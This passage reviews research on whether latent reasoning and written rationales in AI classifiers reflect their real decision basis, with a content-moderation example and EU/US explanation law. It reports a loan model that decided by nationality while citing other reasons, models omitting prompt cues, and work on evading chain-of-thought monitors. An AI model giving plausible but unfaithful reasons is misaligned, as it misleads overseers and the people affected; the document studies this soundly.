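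A second test is more demanding because it doesn't require the expected solution. Dilgren and Wiegreffe proposed a step that a latent token might represent, changed one of that step's numbers in the question, and checked whether the value read from the token changed to match. For example, if Carmen solved four crosswords, the value should change from 30 to 40. For Coconut with GPT-2, they confirmed a full chain of steps for 67% of correct answers when they required all three such changes to work, and for 93% when they required only one. Rates were much lower for wrong answers.

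This shows that the readings track the question, which a chance resemblance would not do. It doesn't show that the answer depends on them, because the experiment changed the question but never the latent tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore describe the recovered chains as plausible hypotheses about how the model reached its answer. They also suggest that the steps may be readable because the models were trained on written solutions. That would be a benefit of training on reasoning, but to establish it they would need to look for the same steps at blank positions in a model trained only on answers.

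### Changing the states instead of reading them

Researchers can test whether a model uses a state by deleting it, shifting it in some direction, or patching it, which means replacing it with the state from another input. For example, they could run the classifier on a post whose author uses the slur as an insult and copy the relevant state into its run on the bus post. If the classifier uses that state to determine who is using the word, the bus post's score should move towards "hateful".

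In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) draw the most optimistic conclusion from such tests, that latent vectors are faithful, compressed versions of written reasoning steps. They studied Coconut and CODI in models of up to eight billion parameters, and trained a linear map to turn latent vectors into the states of a model writing the same steps. The map raised the cosine similarity between the two, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction, by 0.61. But a map that always produced the writing model's average state might also score well, so the similarity may be weak evidence that the latent vectors encode the steps of a particular problem.

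Their interventions point to a weaker conclusion too. Removing all the latent vectors changed only 10.7% of answers. It lowered the log-probability of the target answer by an average of 0.15, which amounts to multiplying the probability by

$$e^{-0.15} \approx 0.86.$$

Nearly nine in ten answers stayed the same without any vectors, although Chang and colleagues call the early vectors critical. Keeping just the first vector reduced the share of changed answers to 8.7%.

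Pushing one early vector towards the desired answer had more effect, changing 21.5% or 24.1% of answers depending on the method. Copying a whole latent sequence into another problem changed only 2.5% of answers, compared with 95.0% for copying a written chain of thought. The paper emphasises that 48.3% of the latent transplants moved the output towards the donor problem's answer. If the output can only move towards or away from that answer, about half would move towards it by chance.

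Chang and colleagues then used what they had found to adjust latent vectors while the models were answering. Accuracy rose in all 120 comparisons they report, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. This consistency suggests that the vectors are useful places to intervene. It doesn't show that the models normally rely on them, because adjusting a vector can change an answer even if that vector otherwise contributes little.

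In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues tested the readable patterns against similar models that lacked the supposed mechanism. One control was trained like Coconut but used fixed, learned placeholders where Coconut feeds its states back in. Another went through Coconut's training stages partly out of order. All the models were versions of GPT-2 Small. The table gives their percentage accuracy with and without the latent tokens or placeholders.

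| Model | Logic, present | Logic, removed | Arithmetic, present | Arithmetic, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, stages mixed | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Placeholders only | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

On the logic puzzles, earlier researchers had found that Coconut's latent tokens seemed to hold several possible paths at once and gradually settle on the right one, which they took as a sign of systematic search. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in the placeholder model, which never feeds a state back in, so the pattern is not specific to latent reasoning. They found roughly the reverse pattern in the version with mixed stages. Removing the latent tokens barely affected Coconut's accuracy, so the pattern was not necessary for the answers either.

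On arithmetic, expected intermediate results appeared more often in the placeholder model than in CODI. But the placeholder model was far less accurate, and it depended less on the tokens that Aswal and colleagues could read. It lost only 5.0 points when they removed the placeholders, while CODI lost 16.2 without its latent tokens.

They also patched states from one problem into another that had a different answer. With $D_{\text{other}}$ for how far the second problem's output was from the first's, and $D_{\text{patched}}$ for the distance that remained after patching, the effect was

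$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{other}}}.$$

A value of 1 means that patching fully restored the first problem's output. On logic puzzles, patching the latent tokens had no such effect, while patching the question's states restored most of the output. On arithmetic, patching all the latent tokens together had a strong effect in both versions of Coconut and in CODI. How much the latent tokens affect the output therefore depends on the task.

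Accuracy after removal can be misleading as well. The mixed-stage Coconut scored 8.3 points higher on arithmetic without its latent tokens, perhaps because its training had left it able to write out the steps instead. A network may use a state when it is available and reach the answer another way when it is not. Aswal and colleagues also found that strongly amplifying certain directions in Coconut's latent tokens changed its answers to logic puzzles more than amplifying random directions did. Those tokens could influence the answers even though the model did not need them.

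The two papers differ more in interpretation than in findings. Both teams found readable states and could change the model's answers by altering them. Chang and colleagues treat this as evidence of faithful reasoning, whereas Aswal and colleagues ask how much the states affect answers when nobody alters them. The second standard is better for explaining a verdict, since a person who contests a removal needs to know what the classifier used. Neither paper settles what training on written steps contributes to readability. Every model that Aswal and colleagues trained had learned from such steps, and their only other control was GPT-2 before any training on the task.

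### Why readable information can go unused

In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) give an unusually clear example of information that a network contains but does not use. They trained small networks from scratch on invented facts and on questions that combine two of them. In everyday terms, the facts might be that Ana's employer is Bela and that Bela was born in Oslo. When asked where Ana's employer was born, the network has to answer "Oslo" without writing "Bela".

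Early in training, the network had memorised its examples but could not answer new two-step questions. Ye and colleagues could still use the logit lens to read "Bela" from its state after "Ana's employer" 92.1% of the time. This rose to 98.8% once the network had learned to combine facts. Someone who saw only these readings might have concluded that it could reason in two steps all along.

The network can use only the text so far, so its state after "Ana's employer" is the same whether or not the question goes on to ask about a birthplace. Training on single facts requires it to name Bela at that point, which is probably why the name is present in that state. Later layers can still fail to use the name for the second step.

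Ye and colleagues used patching to test whether the network uses its state after "Ana's employer" to represent Bela, who is Ana's employer. They inserted that state at the same place in another question, such as what language Carl's neighbour speaks. If the state represents Bela, the network should answer with Bela's language. Early in training it almost never did, but it began to as it learned to combine facts. During that time, the states for the same person in different questions also became more alike, which presumably let the later layers treat them the same way.

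Something similar could happen in rationale training. A model that learns to write that the author uses the slur "only to report what another person said" must represent the fact that the slur is quoted in the hidden states it uses to write the rationale. A probe might find that information easily, even if the classification head still bases its verdict on the slur alone. Rationale training would then have made the right reason easier to detect inside the model, but the verdict still wouldn't depend on it.

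### From arithmetic to hateful posts

The evidence from latent reasoning only partly applies to text classification. In arithmetic, researchers know which intermediate results to look for, and each is often a single token. For their test with altered questions, Dilgren and Wiegreffe kept only 460 problems, whose numbers were all different and one token long. Researchers have no such list of intermediate results for the bus post, and a network could have many ways of representing the fact that the writer is quoting.

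The logic puzzles are closer to classification, because the model decides whether something belongs to a category, and latent tokens mattered least there. Chang and colleagues also tested yes/no questions from a set called StrategyQA. They report that adjusting latent vectors raised accuracy by up to 1.5 points, but this reveals little about what the vectors contain. If short decisions need few silent steps, it may be a mistake to look for a hidden chain of thought in a classifier.

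In DHRD, researchers can read only the state that feeds the classification head and the layers below it, because the model has no latent tokens. A logit lens would work poorly there because the reasoning head learns to predict the marker that comes next. On the bus post, the lens would probably show that marker instead of a verdict or a reason. Researchers would need to apply the classification head to earlier layers, or train a probe to detect quotation and patch the representation it finds.

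A successful probe would still not show that the rationales had helped, because DHRD leaves most of the original language model unchanged, and that model may already represent quotation well enough for a probe to detect it. Only a comparison with the same model trained on labels alone could show what the rationales added.

None of these studies tests whether training on written rationales makes a model's internals easier to read. Wadhwa and colleagues compare models trained with and without written rationales, but measure only how early the answer appears. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* compares what classifiers rely on, but its rationales are highlighted words, and it finds that training on them does not make classifiers rely on those words more. Until someone tests this for written rationales, a platform that adopts DHRD has no good reason to expect its engineers to find the basis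 of a verdict more easily than they would in a label-only classifier.

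## When a classifier does write a rationale, is it the reason for the decision?

Instead of DHRD, the platform could use a classifier that writes a rationale before every label. How much the platform loses by choosing DHRD depends on how useful that rationale would be. If the rationale didn't affect the label, or hid the real reason for it, the person who wrote the bus post would gain little from reading it.

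### Cutting, corrupting and cueing

To test whether a written rationale is the reason for a decision, researchers can cut it short or insert an error into it and see whether the decision changes. They can also plant a cue in the input and see whether the rationale mentions it.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the cutting and error tests on a model with 175 billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice questions after writing roughly four sentences of reasoning. In the cutting test, it had to answer with none of those sentences, then with only the first, and so on. In the error test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the first model continued from there.

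Suppose a tester runs the cutting test on two guard models that write the same rationale for the bus post. The table shows the probability each model gives to "not hateful" after each cut.

| Rationale the model keeps | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| "The writer repeats the slur only to report what another person said." | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| That sentence and "The writer condemns the word and attacks nobody." | 0.92 | 0.92 |

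Without its rationale, model A would have labelled the post hateful, while model B would have passed it anyway. Lanham and colleagues summarise such results as the area over a curve,

$$\text{AOC} = 1 - \int_0^1 s(f)\,df,$$

where $s(f)$ is the share of answers that match the original when the model keeps a fraction $f$ of its text. For model A on this post, $s$ is 0 with no text and 1 with half or all of it. If straight lines join those points, the AOC is 0.25. For model B it is 0.

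Model B's rationale could still be true despite its score. The model may have recognised the quotation while reading the post, then written down the reason it had already used. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after a decision can still be faithful. Model A's score does not prove that its rationale is complete, because the test does not show what led the model to write those sentences.

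For the error test, the tester could change the first sentence to "The writer uses the slur to insult the driver". *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that this tests something different from cutting. Cutting shows whether the model needs its text, and an error shows whether wrong text constrains what follows. Either edit can mislead if it produces text unlike anything the model would write, since the model may then behave oddly.

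For the cue test, the tester could add "A moderator has already marked this post as hateful" to the input. If the label changes and the only reason in the new rationale is that the post attacks the driver, the rationale is missing a cause of the new label.

### A loan model that never gave its reason

A rationale can determine a decision without revealing the reason for it. *Do models say what they learn?* illustrates this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter chat model, to approve or reject applications for $5,000 loans. Each invented applicant had an age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. In the main experiment, the correct answer was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The prompt did not include this rule. It instructed the model to assess whether the applicant would repay, write out its reasoning and then make a recommendation.

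The model was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training strengthens those that earn a higher reward. A correct recommendation earned up to 2 points. Following the format and giving a valid answer earned up to half a point each, but the content of the reasoning earned no points.

The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps. On 2,000 new applications, its recommendations followed nationality about 99.5% of the time. Yet it never gave nationality as a reason. It used the word "Canadian" or "American" in 43.9% of its responses, barely more than the 42.8% before training, and usually only when restating the applicant's details.

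The model gave reasons other than nationality. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the applicant was a 65-year-old man who spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. The model described the deficit as a minor concern when he was Canadian, but cited the risk of financial strain and his approaching retirement when he was American.

The next experiment used 1,200 responses that did not mention nationality, switching the nationality in each application but keeping the original reasoning. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. The reasoning therefore strongly influenced the recommendations, and this model might well do respectably on a test that cuts the reasoning or adds errors to it. But nationality had determined which recommendation the reasoning favored. Barez and colleagues call this kind of reasoning causal, because changing it would change the answer,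 but not faithful.

One commenter suggested that the text might matter less than the 85% implies. The model may decide from nationality before it writes, then use its own text as a reminder that it has no reason to double-check. In response, one of the authors repeated the test but let the model add to the old reasoning before making a recommendation. The share of unchanged recommendations fell to 75%.

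Other experiments used rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. The model learned nearly all of them but seldom gave the deciding attribute as a reason. Net income was the main exception, but the model used it inconsistently. Under a rule that favoured applicants who spent more than they earned, it called surpluses too small to support a loan and deficits too small to matter. GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether each response relied on the attribute, read the responses one at a time, so it could not catch such contradictions. According to the paper, the method therefore makes the reasoning look more faithful than it was.

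They describe the work as preliminary, incomplete and below publication standard. They tested only one model, and its earlier training as a chat assistant may have discouraged it from citing nationality. The rules were also so simple that the model didn't need to reason to reach an answer.

In rationale training, unlike in reinforcement learning, a student model imitates a teacher's text. But this doesn't reward the student for stating its own reasons either, especially when the teacher already knew the label. Suppose a platform's moderators had been harsher on posts in one dialect. A classifier trained on their decisions might describe a quoted slur as "repeating an insult" in that dialect and "reporting an insult" in another. Each rationale would seem reasonable to the person who received it, and people would find the pattern only by comparing matched posts.

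### The case against rationales, and the reply

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. It is not sufficient because a convincing explanation can accompany a decision that had another cause. In one experiment they review, researchers arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter on a new question and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. In another experiment, researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

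A model's written steps can also fail to lead to its answer. For example, a model might calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in a later line without comment. Anyone who continued with 16 would get a different result.

People can find the basis of a decision by examining a model's weights or internal states, so they don't need a chain of thought.

Barez and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because a language model computes many things in parallel, whereas text presents steps one at a time. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it combined a remembered pattern for sums of roughly that size with a separate calculation. When asked how it did this, it described carrying digits. Several parallel routes can also lead to the same answer, so a model may still answer 12 after someone deletes "144 = 12 × 12" from its working for the square root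 of 144.

They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought treat it as a way to interpret models, including 16 of the 42 on medical AI. They object to relying on the text without further checks, but they do not recommend abandoning it. In a revised version of the paper, they endorse using chain of thought for "communicative and monitoring benefits".

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This is a fair objection to cue tests, because a short rationale has to leave something out, and a model that sees a suggested answer may still do the calculation it describes. The objection is weaker for the loan model, whose text omitted the only attribute that determined the correct answer.

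Counting mentions is also imprecise. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A published rate therefore depends partly on the method used to judge whether a rationale acknowledges the cue.

Written reasoning should be most informative on tasks that a model cannot do without it, because a model that needs to write down intermediate results is less able to write something unrelated to its answer. Scott Emmons and colleagues made a related claim in the title of a 2025 paper, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*.

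### Does classification need written steps?

The results of Lanham and colleagues partly support this idea. The table shows four of their eight question sets.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AOC, cutting | AOC, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
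| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, where the model did badly without it. It changed fewer than 10% of answers on ARC Easy and two other sets of science questions. Answers on LogiQA depended on the reasoning more than those on any other set except AQuA, but the reasoning barely improved accuracy. On HellaSwag, the model followed its reasoning often enough to lower its accuracy by almost five points. A model can therefore depend on reasoning it doesn't need, even when that reasoning makes it less accurate.

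Newer models also write a lot of text that makes no difference to the answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on seven sets of reasoning problems. At each written step, they used the logit lens to estimate the probability of the correct answer, and counted the model as committed if that probability exceeded 0.3. They also checked whether the text had already stated the answer. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps, averaged across models and problem sets.

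Of the mismatches they detected, 58.0% occurred after the internal signal had settled, while the model was still writing. To test whether this later text mattered, they replaced some of it with text from elsewhere. Accuracy changed by 0.2 points, well within what chance would produce, while replacing neighbouring or randomly chosen steps hurt accuracy more.

The timing figure is less certain than the replacement test, because a logit lens may detect the model's next word instead of its eventual answer, as Han and colleagues found with probes. Two other methods of reading the model's states mostly agreed with the lens, however. Even if the timing is right and the last sentences of a rationale have no effect on the answer, the earlier ones may have led the model to it.

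Across 35 combinations of model and problem set, Li and colleagues also found that the internal signal and the text agreed less where writing improved accuracy more (correlation −0.42). This complicates the view that text is most trustworthy where the model needs it, but one set of planning puzzles strongly influenced the result, and the rank correlation was not statistically significant.

*Bypassing the Rationale* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) tested the influence of written steps more directly, by patching the model's internal states at the reasoning tokens and comparing the resulting loss of performance with the loss from patching control tokens. Plausible reasoning sometimes had almost no influence, and its influence varied with the model and the task. A platform would therefore have to test its own classifier to learn how much the rationale affects its decisions.

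Models seem able to do ordinary text classification without writing a rationale, judging by the accuracy results of Xu and colleagues and of Sreedhar and colleagues. Custom policies may be an exception.

But a classifier that does not need a rationale may still follow the one it writes. The loan model followed its rationale, although it could have made every decision from a single word. In the errors that Zhu and colleagues examined, the answer hardly ever contradicted the rationale. So if a classifier writes a rationale before it labels the bus post, the rationale may well affect the label. It is harder to find out why the classifier wrote "the writer condemns the word" instead of "the writer insults the driver".

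### Training the label to depend on the text

Some developers try to prevent a model from bypassing its rationale. *PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) used a language model with 20 billion parameters to write a rationale for each possible answer to a question. A second model, with 220 million parameters, read the question and the rationales and scored the answers. For the bus post, the large model would write one rationale for "hateful" and one for "not hateful", and the small model would read the post and both rationales and score the two labels.

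In training, the small model also received corrupted rationales, with every word hidden or 30% of the words replaced at random. For these, its target was less certain. If $Q_k$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, and there are $K$ answers, the new target is

$$Q'_k = (1-\epsilon)\,Q_k + \frac{\epsilon}{K},$$

where $\epsilon$ lies between 0 and 1. With two labels and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the target for the correct label drops from 1 to 0.9. Training thus penalises the model for being fully confident when the rationale is missing or garbled.

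This did not reduce accuracy. PINTO scored 2.2 to 3.0 points higher than a model without rationales on four sets of questions. But it needs more computing, because the large model has to write several rationales for every new question.

Under this formula, the correct answer still has the highest target for any $\epsilon$ below 1. This is a weakness, because the small model learns to be less sure without a good rationale but still to answer correctly. When Wang and colleagues gave it rationales written for a different question, accuracy fell by only 2.62 points on CommonsenseQA and 1.55 on OpenBookQA. Without the penalty, it fell by 0.88 and 0.35 points. The wrong rationales still discussed the right answer options, so they may have kept some useful information, but the model probably took most of its answers from the question.

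*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) reports a stronger effect on an artificial task, using a training penalty that ties the label to the rationale's internal states. A model trained without the penalty wrote every label correctly, but its rationale's states carried little information about the label. Patching those states changed its label in 31% of cases, compared with 73% to 89% for models trained with the penalty. Most of the models trained with the penalty kept their perfect accuracy in a harder version of the task, but one fell to 81.25%. The experiment required knowing the true state behind each example and having a fixed rule for its label, and a moderator usually has neither.

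### Classifiers that see only the words they select

Select-then-predict classifiers are stricter. The network that gives the label, called the predictor, receives only the words that a selector has picked, so it cannot bypass them. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, built such classifiers for film reviews and set the selector a target of about 10% of the words. For a text of $L$ words, they penalised it by

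$$\Big(\sum_{l=1}^{L} M_l - 0.1L\Big)^2,$$

where $M_l$ is 1 if the selector keeps word $l$ and 0 if it does not. They also trained smaller versions to imitate the selections and predictions of a larger one. The table gives their accuracy over ten runs.

| Network | Full review | Selected words | Selected words, with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 91.4% | 91.2% | – |
| BERT Small | 88.9% | 88.1% | 90.6% |
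| BERT Mini | 87.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |

Without a teacher, using a tenth of the words lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 points. Adding the teacher more than made up for this loss, but the smaller networks that read full reviews had no teacher, so the comparison favours selection. The loss was much larger on CIFAR-100, a set of images that the networks sorted into 20 classes. Without a teacher, using about 15% of each image lowered accuracy by 11.7 to 25.8 points.

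Film reviews may be an unusually easy case, since a few words often reveal the verdict. Brinner and Zarrieß found that four select-then-predict classifiers scored 1.0 to 3.5 F1 points lower than a standard one on film reviews and 2.3 to 15.8 points lower on biology abstracts, which the classifiers had to match to scientific hypotheses. Part of the difficulty is that the selector and predictor train each other. If the selector starts with poor choices, the predictor may learn to use them, which then reinforces those choices in the selector.

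The bus post has 18 tokens, so a 10% limit would leave about two. If the selector kept "called" and "Nobody", the platform could truthfully say that the predictor saw nothing else, but the selector might still be using those words as a code for the label. Dai and Goebel acknowledge this risk and argue that imitating a sound teacher gives the selector less opportunity to develop such codes.

They also argue against judging selected words by how sensible they look. If a cancer classifier selects the name of a hospital, that selection exposes a flaw in the training data. Similarly, a removal notice that highlighted only the slur would give the person who wrote the bus post a good reason to appeal.

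Brinner and Zarrieß avoid the loss of accuracy by letting the classifier read the full text. The same network gives each word an importance score. Training adjusts these scores so that the network can identify the correct label from the high-scoring words alone but not from the remaining words. It does not train the network to classify either set of words on its own. Their classifier's F1 was 0.777 on the abstracts and 0.975 on the film reviews, compared with 0.776 and 0.965 for the standard classifier.

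Removing the highest-scoring words from the abstracts lowered the probability of the correct label by 0.697 on average, compared with 0.472 for the best of the four select-then-predict classifiers. The highlighted words therefore did affect this classifier's predictions. But it can use every word in the text, so it could highlight only "Nobody should be using that word" in the bus post even if the slur also affected its score.

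## What do affected people lose when the rationale is no longer written?

When a classifier writes no rationale, the person affected by its decision has none to read. Besides this loss of transparency and contestability, Xu and colleagues warn that DHRD could amplify biases on data unlike its training data, and that people could misuse it for high-volume surveillance or censorship. They also expect it to improve moderation, because it might check whether a post's meaning breaks a policy instead of looking for keywords. If that worked for the bus post, the platform would not remove it, which would help its author more than an explanation of the removal would.

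Xu and colleagues measured accuracy and speed but none of these risks, so the size of the loss is unknown. People lose explanations when DHRD replaces a classifier or moderator that used to give reasons, but not when it replaces a label-only classifier, which writes no rationale either.

To reduce the risks, Xu and colleagues propose a staged release with usage policies, and model cards (documents that describe a model's performance and limits) that report accuracy and calibration for each group of people. A model card might show that a classifier wrongly removes twice as many posts in one dialect as in another. It would not help the woman who wrote the bus post find out why the platform removed it. An appeal might, but they propose appeals only for high-stakes uses, and a platform could easily decide that one deleted post does not qualify.

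Appeals also need reviewers, and a fast classifier can create more work for them. At the speeds Xu and colleagues measured, Llama-3.1-8B could label about 36 million posts a day with DHRD and about 360,000 if it wrote its reasoning. If people appealed one decision in 10,000, reviewers would get about 3,600 appeals a day instead of 36. A platform that used to screen only reported posts might start screening every post. Xu and colleagues mention this kind of rebound effect but don't estimate its size.

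### The steps of an appeal

To get the bus post restored, its author first has to learn that the platform acted against it. She may not notice if the platform shows the post to fewer people without deleting it. She then needs to know which rule the post broke and how. With that information she can dispute a fact ("I was quoting another passenger") or the reading of the rule ("your ban on slurs does not cover quotation"). Finally, somebody with the authority to restore the post has to consider her argument.

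A rationale helps her learn the grounds and choose her argument. It does nothing for people who never hear of the decision, and little for those whose reviewer spends five seconds on each case. The chance that a wrongly removed post comes back is

$$P(\text{restored}) = P(\text{learns})\;P(\text{appeals}\mid\text{learns})\;P(\text{succeeds}\mid\text{appeals}).$$

Explanations alone correct few errors when most people don't appeal. In a hypothetical case, a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts and notifies every author. If 5% of them appeal and 60% of the appeals succeed, the platform restores 30 posts. If good explanations doubled the appeals and raised the success rate to 80%, it would restore 80, and 920 would stay down. Explanations could do more good indirectly, if those 80 successful appeals revealed the same fault and the platform fixed it.

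### One removal, three notices

Suppose the platform's policy bans slurs used as insults but allows people to quote them in order to object. The classifier does not apply this exception and responds only to the slur. The table compares three versions of the system, all of which remove the bus post because it contains a slur.

| | Label only | Faithful rationale | Plausible but unfaithful rationale |
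|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | "Your post broke our rules on hateful content." | "Your post contains a slur. The system did not consider who was using it." | "Your post repeats a slur without making clear that you reject it." |
| The author's likely argument | A guess, or a general defence of the post | The policy allows quoted slurs | The last sentence makes her disapproval clear |
| What the reviewer is likely to check | The whole post against the whole policy | Whether the exception applies | Whether the disapproval is clear enough |
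| The author's next post about a slur | She doesn't know what to change | She knows that the slur triggers removal | She condemns the word more strongly and loses the post again |

With the unfaithful rationale, the appeal is about clarity, which played no part in the removal. The author may lose, since a strict reviewer could find "Nobody should be using that word" too mild. If she wins, the platform may record the problem as ambiguous wording. Its developers might then collect more examples of ambiguous posts, which would not fix a classifier that ignores quotation.

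The author who received only a label is in some ways better off than one who received an unfaithful rationale, because she knows that she has not been given a reason. She can defend the post as a whole, and no false reason misleads the reviewer. An unfaithful rationale can still help by accident, for instance by pointing the reviewer to the sentence that shows the author's disapproval. But it can also make people lose more than an argument. The loan model rejected applicants for their nationality but cited their finances, and those applicants might have spent months cutting their expenses before they applied again.

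### A customer with good credit on paper

The facts of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025, resemble the unfaithful notice. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, it gave her a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally.

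The Vienna court that heard her case saw clear signs that this information was wrong. The information indicated that CK had very good credit, yet the profiling behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. Nobody could use such an explanation to contest the refusal, because it supported the opposite decision.

An Austrian court had already ruled in October 2019 that the company owed CK a better explanation, or at least better reasons for withholding one. The city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling then decided the company had done enough, although the company had supplied nothing more. CK went back to court, and the European ruling came in February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian one.

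The case concerned the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. When a contract or the person's consent justifies such a decision, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this information is mainly meant to let people use their rights under Article 22. A company must therefore explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, and it cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

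The words "actually applied" amount to a requirement of faithfulness, so a fluent rationale unrelated to the decision would not meet it. But the court also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough, an objection that might also apply to a long chain of thought. For profiling like CK's, it suggested that a company could explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

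CK also wanted to check the explanation. A court-appointed expert had recommended giving her the formula, the value assigned to each factor and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The ruling doesn't guarantee her all of that. If a company claims that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. The person may therefore have to rely on an official to confirm that the explanation is faithful.

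### What other laws require

The GDPR would probably not help the person who wrote the bus post, because losing one post is unlikely to count as a significant effect. Someone whose account is suspended when they need it for work would have a stronger case. Other rules apply in different circumstances and require different explanations. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online platforms in the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act covers certain high-risk uses of AI, and Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the United States.

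| Rule | Applies from | Decisions covered | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | May 2018 | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles applied to their data |
| DSA, Articles 17 and 20 | February 2024 | Removal, demotion and other restrictions on users' content | The facts relied on, the rule, why the content breaks it, and a free complaint procedure |
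| AI Act, Article 86 | August 2026, though its effect before December 2027 is unclear | Decisions that use the output of listed high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Regulation B | 1970s | Refusals of credit and similar decisions | The specific principal reasons |

The GDPR comes closest to requiring an explanation of how the system worked. The others mainly concern the grounds of the decision, and none of them requires a model to write out its reasoning.

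The DSA is the most useful of these laws to the author of the bus post. It also requires the platform to disclose any use of automation in the decision. She has at least six months to complain, and the platform may not decide her complaint by automated means alone. (Small companies are exempt from the complaint rules.)

Label-only systems and DHRD make Article 17 difficult to comply with, because the platform has to explain why the post broke the rule but the classifier produces only a score. Having moderators write the explanations is expensive for millions of removals. It is cheaper to use a template or have a language model write a justification afterwards. A duty to give reasons could therefore lead platforms to provide plausible but unfaithful rationales, unless somebody checks them against the classifier's behaviour.

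Regulation B deals with this problem more directly. A lender cannot simply state that an applicant's score was too low. The official commentary requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, so a notice from the loan model that cited financial strain would have been false. But the commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be enough.

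Article 86 of the AI Act is broader than the GDPR in one respect, because it also covers decisions people make with the help of an AI system. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and only to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which does not include content moderation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives employment, education, law enforcement, migration, essential services and the administration of justice as examples from that list.

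The legislation does not settle when people can begin to use Article 86. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, left the article unchanged, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies to it. But the regulation postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, which now apply from 2 December 2027. A company could argue that until then no system has the high-risk status that Article 86 requires. A rejected job applicant could reply that the article refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could have postponed the article but did not.

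The AI Omnibus also exempts operators of a high-risk system already in use when the postponed rules take effect, unless the system's design later changes significantly. Read literally, this could permanently exclude a hiring classifier from Article 86 if it was installed in 2026 and never redesigned. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

### Do explanations help people contest decisions?

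These laws assume that people who understand a decision are better able to challenge it. Experiments have mostly tested whether explanations make people feel fairly treated. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues showed 267 people loan decisions and varied whether these came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the outcome. Explanations improved people's ratings of how fair the information was, and the option to contest improved their ratings of how fair the procedure was. The team found no evidence that human oversight affected either rating.

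Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several forms of appeal against automated moderation in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020). None made the system seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal, and none made people feel more in control. In their written appeals, participants disputed the decision as well as the use of automation, the system's inconsistency and the aims of moderation. A rationale for one removal would not have answered the broader complaints.

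*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. Moderators chose when to explain, so the explanations may not have caused the whole difference. The result also concerns learning to follow the rules, which helps someone who broke a rule but not someone whose post was removed despite following them.

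None of these three studies measured whether explanations help people overturn wrong decisions, or compared faithful explanations with unfaithful ones. The missing comparison matters because a person who reads a single notice usually can't tell which kind it contains. An unfaithful rationale could raise fairness ratings as much as a faithful one while leading people to appeal on the wrong grounds.

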